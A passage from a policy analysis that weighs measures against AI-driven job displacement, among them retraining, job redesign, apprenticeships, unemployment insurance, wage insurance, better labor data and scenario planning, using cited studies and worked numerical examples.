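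The longest American experience with expensive support for displaced workers is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962 for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It offered them training and extra income support while they trained. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), a review from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, concludes that the program failed to reach many of the people Congress meant it for.

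Studies disagree about whether Trade Adjustment Assistance helped the workers it did reach. An evaluation for the Labor Department by D'Amico and Schochet (2012) found that participants were still earning less than similar unemployed workers four years after losing their jobs, partly because they had spent time in training instead of at work. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) found instead that workers in the program earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of that period.

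Hyman's method is more convincing. Some of the government investigators who ruled on applications were more lenient than others, and each group of workers got an investigator almost at random, so Hyman could compare similar workers who did and didn't get help. The other evaluation compared people who chose the program with people who didn't, and those who chose it may have had worse prospects to begin with.

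The best results come from sectoral training, in which a program works with employers in a growing industry to teach the skills they want. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomized trials of such programs and found lasting earnings gains of more than 10 percent. But these programs screened applicants and served low-wage workers, so it is unclear how well they would work for a 50-year-old financial analyst.

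AI adds a risk that the earlier programs hardly faced, which is that it could take over a worker's new job before the higher pay covers the cost of training. Suppose a course costs $10,000 and raises a worker's pay from $40,000 to $44,000. The raise covers the cost in two and a half years. If AI takes over the new job after two years, the course has lost money, even though it taught skills that employers wanted at the time.

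The Niskanen Center's *We must diversify our workforce bets* recommends that governments support many routes to retraining rather than bet heavily on one, which is sensible when nobody knows which occupations will last. But a variety of routes doesn't help much in the massive displacement scenario. If there are two openings for every ten job seekers, training determines which two get hired, but the other eight are still unemployed.

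### Job redesign

Redesigning a job means deciding which of its tasks AI should do, which a person should do, and how that person should use the time saved. It is the most popular measure among employers. Mitchell reports that nearly 70 percent of the leaders in the November survey expected it to be among their most important responses to AI over the next two years.

Suppose AI saves each of ten employees four hours a week. The total is 40 hours, or one full-time job, but the savings are spread across ten people. The company has to either move tasks around until one person's job is empty or find something useful for all ten to do with the extra time. If each of them now spends an hour and a half a week checking the AI's work, the company has only 25 spare hours, which is less than a full-time job.

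Matt Rosenbaum, a researcher at The Conference Board, makes a similar point in Mitchell's article, warning that time saved doesn't necessarily mean fewer employees or lower costs. The November report includes three planning tools: the Workflow Realization Screen, the Work Transition Ledger and the Value Capture Bridge. They are meant to help companies examine a whole workflow, see how AI changes the work in it, and check whether the change produces measurable benefits. The tools are too new for anyone to know whether companies that use them make better decisions.

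Redesigning work doesn't always help workers. A manager who reviews the work of ten people may find new tasks for all of them, but may also find that nine are enough. Seventeen percent of leaders listed cutting full-time staff in areas affected by AI as a top planning action. The outcome depends mostly on whether customers want more from the company, as they did at IKEA's largest operator when it moved call center staff into selling design services.

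### Entry-level hiring

In most exposed occupations, AI's clearest effect so far is that employers hire fewer young people. InvestmentNews reports that young financial advisers are worried about this. Retraining does little for young workers, since many have only just finished their education.

Employers have a reason to hire too few beginners even when they will need experienced staff later. Suppose a junior analyst costs a bank $40,000 more than she produces over her first two years, and then produces $15,000 a year more than she costs. If she stays for another five years, the bank gains $35,000 overall. If she leaves after two more years, it loses $10,000, and a competitor gets an analyst it didn't have to train.

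AI makes this worse by doing the simple work that used to pay for part of a beginner's training. If the loss in the first two years rises to $80,000, the bank loses money even if she stays for all five years. Each bank then has a reason to leave the training to the others, and in ten years none of them can find experienced analysts. But if AI can do the experienced analysts' work by then, the banks were right not to hire her.

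Governments can help pay to train beginners by funding some of the instruction in apprenticeships, where employers pay a lower wage at first while the apprentice learns on the job. Approving registered apprenticeships faster, as The Conference Board advised in 2024, would help, but law firms and banks have much less experience with them than construction, which has long trained the largest share of registered apprentices.

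A subsidy also costs more than it seems to, because the government can't easily tell which beginners a company would have hired anyway. If it pays $10,000 for each of 100 hires and the company would have made 80 of them without the subsidy, each of the 20 additional jobs costs $50,000.

### Unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance is a joint federal and state program that replaces part of people's pay after they lose a job through no fault of their own, for up to 26 weeks in most states. States commonly aim to replace about half of a worker's previous pay, up to a cap, which matters a lot for the kinds of workers AI threatens.

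If unemployment benefits replace half of a worker's pay up to a cap of $600 a week, a cashier who earned $800 a week gets $400, while an analyst who earned $2,500 gets $600, or 24 percent. A Brookings survey of policy ideas includes proposals to address this gap by making the benefits more generous for white-collar workers.

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for relying on this program. It exists in every state, and spending rises automatically when people lose their jobs, whatever the cause. A universal basic income, by contrast, would require a very large budget and a new delivery system. The case is strong because payments can start before people agree on which scenario has arrived.

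But a graduate looking for a first job gets nothing, because the program pays only people who have lost a job. Equitable Growth notes that it also excludes millions of part-time, self-employed and gig workers. That exclusion could matter more if companies replace employees with freelancers, or if laid-off office workers turn to freelancing.

Critics of generous benefits worry that people will take longer to find work, and many studies do find that longer or higher benefits lengthen unemployment somewhat. However, Furman (2024) points out that US unemployment benefits are among the least generous in the OECD, yet the US ranks near the bottom of the group for employment among people aged 25 to 54. A comparison between countries can't isolate the effect of benefits, but it suggests that keeping them low isn't enough to keep people in work. And if jobs are scarce, a slower search does little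 harm, because someone else takes the job.

The program would have to be much larger under the massive displacement scenario. If 14 million more people were out of work, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, and each received $500 a week, the cost would be $364 billion a year. Benefits would also run out too early. When finding a job takes an average of 20 months, a six-month benefit covers less than a third of that time.

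Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* warns against relying on a single program. Unemployment insurance works best for people moving between similar jobs. If companies no longer hire bookkeepers, a laid-off bookkeeper who spends six months looking for another bookkeeping job may end up with no savings and no better prospects.

### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays people who take a new job at lower pay. If a worker earned $60,000 and the new job pays $44,000, a program that covers half the gap adds $8,000 a year, usually for a couple of years. The worker loses less by taking the job and has time to earn raises before the payments end.

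*AI Disruption Plan* (Horwitz and Moller, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, proposes federal wage insurance for people who lose their jobs to AI. The US has already tried this on a small scale through Trade Adjustment Assistance, which included wage insurance for workers aged 50 and over. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares workers just above that age with workers just below it. Eligible workers went back to work sooner and earned more over the following years. The researchers estimate that the program paid for itself, because people who work pay taxes and don't collect unemployment benefits.

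This is some of the best evidence for any of these measures, and wage insurance is well suited to uneven disruption, where many people will have to move from shrinking office jobs to growing jobs that pay them less. But the people in the study could find jobs if they accepted lower pay, which many people couldn't do under massive displacement. Wage insurance pays nothing to someone who can't find work at any wage, so spending on it could stay low in the worst months of a crisis.

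It could also push down pay, because employers may offer less if they know that the government will cover half of any gap. A small program for older factory workers wouldn't change what employers offer, so the study can't rule this out for a program that covers millions.

### Better labor data

Government statistics weren't designed to measure how AI affects jobs. Survey estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely, and estimates of how far young workers have fallen behind differ between payroll records and Census Bureau data.

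*Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI*, a brief from the research center GovAI, recommends more frequent data on how people use AI, better tracking of workers as they change jobs, and close study of the most vulnerable groups. In the Upjohn Institute's *Preparing workers for AI*, Michael Horrigan, a former associate commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, calls for continuously updated maps of occupations, tasks and skills. A National Academies study recommends partnerships between government and business to share real-time data on skills, wages and training, according to Work Shift's *Ensuring That AI Helps Workers*.

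Companies have the most useful information, such as which tasks they have handed to AI and which vacancies they have decided not to fill, but they also have good reasons to keep it secret. A voluntary data-sharing partnership would probably attract the companies with the best news to report, so governments may need to require companies to share some of the data.

Better data cost little compared with retraining or benefits and help in every scenario, but only if somebody acts on them. A government that spends two years debating a new program after unemployment rises would gain little from learning about the rise two months earlier.

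### What schools and colleges can do

Educators' decisions take the longest to have an effect. A student who starts a four-year degree in fall 2027 will finish in 2031, after the period that most of the current scenarios cover. Colleges therefore have to plan before they know which scenario will occur, and they can't change their programs quickly afterward.

Stackable credentials reduce a student's risk of training for an occupation that AI then largely takes over. If that happens after two years, a student halfway through a conventional degree has no credential to show an employer, while one who has been earning one-year certificates has two. The certificates help only if they are useful outside the shrinking occupation, so a certificate in statistics is a safer choice than one in a particular accounting software package.

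Colleges could also give students more practice at real work, in case AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than experience. Work placements would be useful in most of the scenarios anyway, and they give students some of the experience that employers have become less willing to provide.

### Targeted or broad help

Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues that AI will affect workers unevenly, and that this calls for targeted, adaptable policies instead of sweeping intervention. If job losses are mostly in call centers and junior office jobs, an expensive program for the entire workforce is wasteful.

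Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the speed and size of job losses doesn't excuse failing to help workers today. If help is delayed, laid-off workers may run out of savings before a new program starts.

The two positions are compatible in principle, because a government could act now and still aim its help at the people who need it. But it would need a way to decide who those people are, and Trade Adjustment Assistance shows how that can go wrong. Workers had to petition the Labor Department and show that they had lost their jobs because of trade. Equitable Growth's review of the program concludes that help has to arrive fast, match the size of the disruption, and let workers decide what to do next.

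Proving why a worker was laid off would be even harder under an AI version. If a company adopts AI, loses a large client and lays off 30 people in the same quarter, nobody can say which of the 30 lost their jobs because of AI. Economists with payroll records for millions of workers still disagree about AI's effect on young people, and a caseworker would have much less data. The Conference Board's 2024 recommendation of targeted support for workers displaced by AI has this problem, and so does Third Way's version of wage insurance.

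Governments could base help on what has happened to a worker, such as a long job search or a large pay cut, without asking why the job was lost. This would cost more because it would also cover people who lost their jobs for reasons other than AI, but those people, such as workers whose factory closed, need the money just as badly.

Brookings' argument for targeted policy also depends on which scenario occurs. Targeted policy is right for uneven disruption, and may be right for what has happened so far. Under massive displacement, it would have to cover a large part of the workforce.

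### Whether anyone can prepare for all four

Governments can prepare for all four scenarios more easily than companies can, because much of their preparation can be laws that cost little until they are needed. For example, Congress could pass a law now that extends unemployment benefits to two years whenever unemployment stays above 8 percent for three months. The law would cost almost nothing if massive displacement never happened. If an extension would cost $350 billion a year and has a 2 percent chance of being needed in any given year, the expected cost is $7 billion a year.

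The government has to pay for retraining in advance. At $10,000 each, retraining the 11 million people McKinsey expects to need new occupations would cost $110 billion, and most of that would be wasted if AI mainly helped people in their current jobs. It makes more sense to test several kinds of training on a small scale now and expand the ones that work if the disruption spreads.

Governments also need agencies that can carry out the rules they write. When Congress raised unemployment benefits in spring 2020, it added a flat $600 a week for everyone, in large part because many states' old computer systems couldn't calculate a percentage of each person's pay. Many people received more than they had earned at work, while others waited weeks for any payment. Governments have to fix such systems before a crisis, and the repairs would also help in an ordinary recession.

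Some measures that suit one scenario do harm in another. Brookings' survey of policy ideas includes a tax on companies' use of AI and public funds that would give everyone a share of the wealth AI creates. The tax might slow job losses in the massive displacement scenario, but in gradual augmentation it would mostly discourage companies from adopting technology that makes workers more productive. A public fund is a better hedge against concentrated gains, which training can't do much about when they go to shareholders. If AI companies earn enormous profits, everyone gets a share. Otherwise, the government may have paid too much for the stock, but it hasn't slowed the adoption of AI.

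Brookings also notes that Anthropic's policy framework offers different tools for each economic scenario. This is more useful than a single list of recommendations, but somebody has to decide when to move from one set to the next, and without thresholds agreed in advance, that decision becomes a political argument during a crisis.

Companies have fewer ways to hedge. An employer with 1,000 workers and $1 million for training can spend $1,000 on each of them to improve how they use AI, or $10,000 on each of 100 people to prepare them for a different occupation. It can't afford both in full, and if it splits the money, it may do neither well. But it can take some steps that are useful in most scenarios, such as telling employees early which tasks it plans to automate and moving people into vacancies before laying anyone off.

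Companies also have little incentive to prepare for the worst scenario. A company that underestimates displacement loses little, because laid-off workers and the government bear most of the cost. Governments therefore shouldn't leave that preparation to employers, even well-meaning ones.

Employers' preparations also affect which scenario happens. In the November survey, 37 percent of leaders expected to invest in AI instead of adding staff. That may be prudent for one company that expects AI to do more of its work, but if most companies do it at once, unemployment could rise substantially without mass layoffs.
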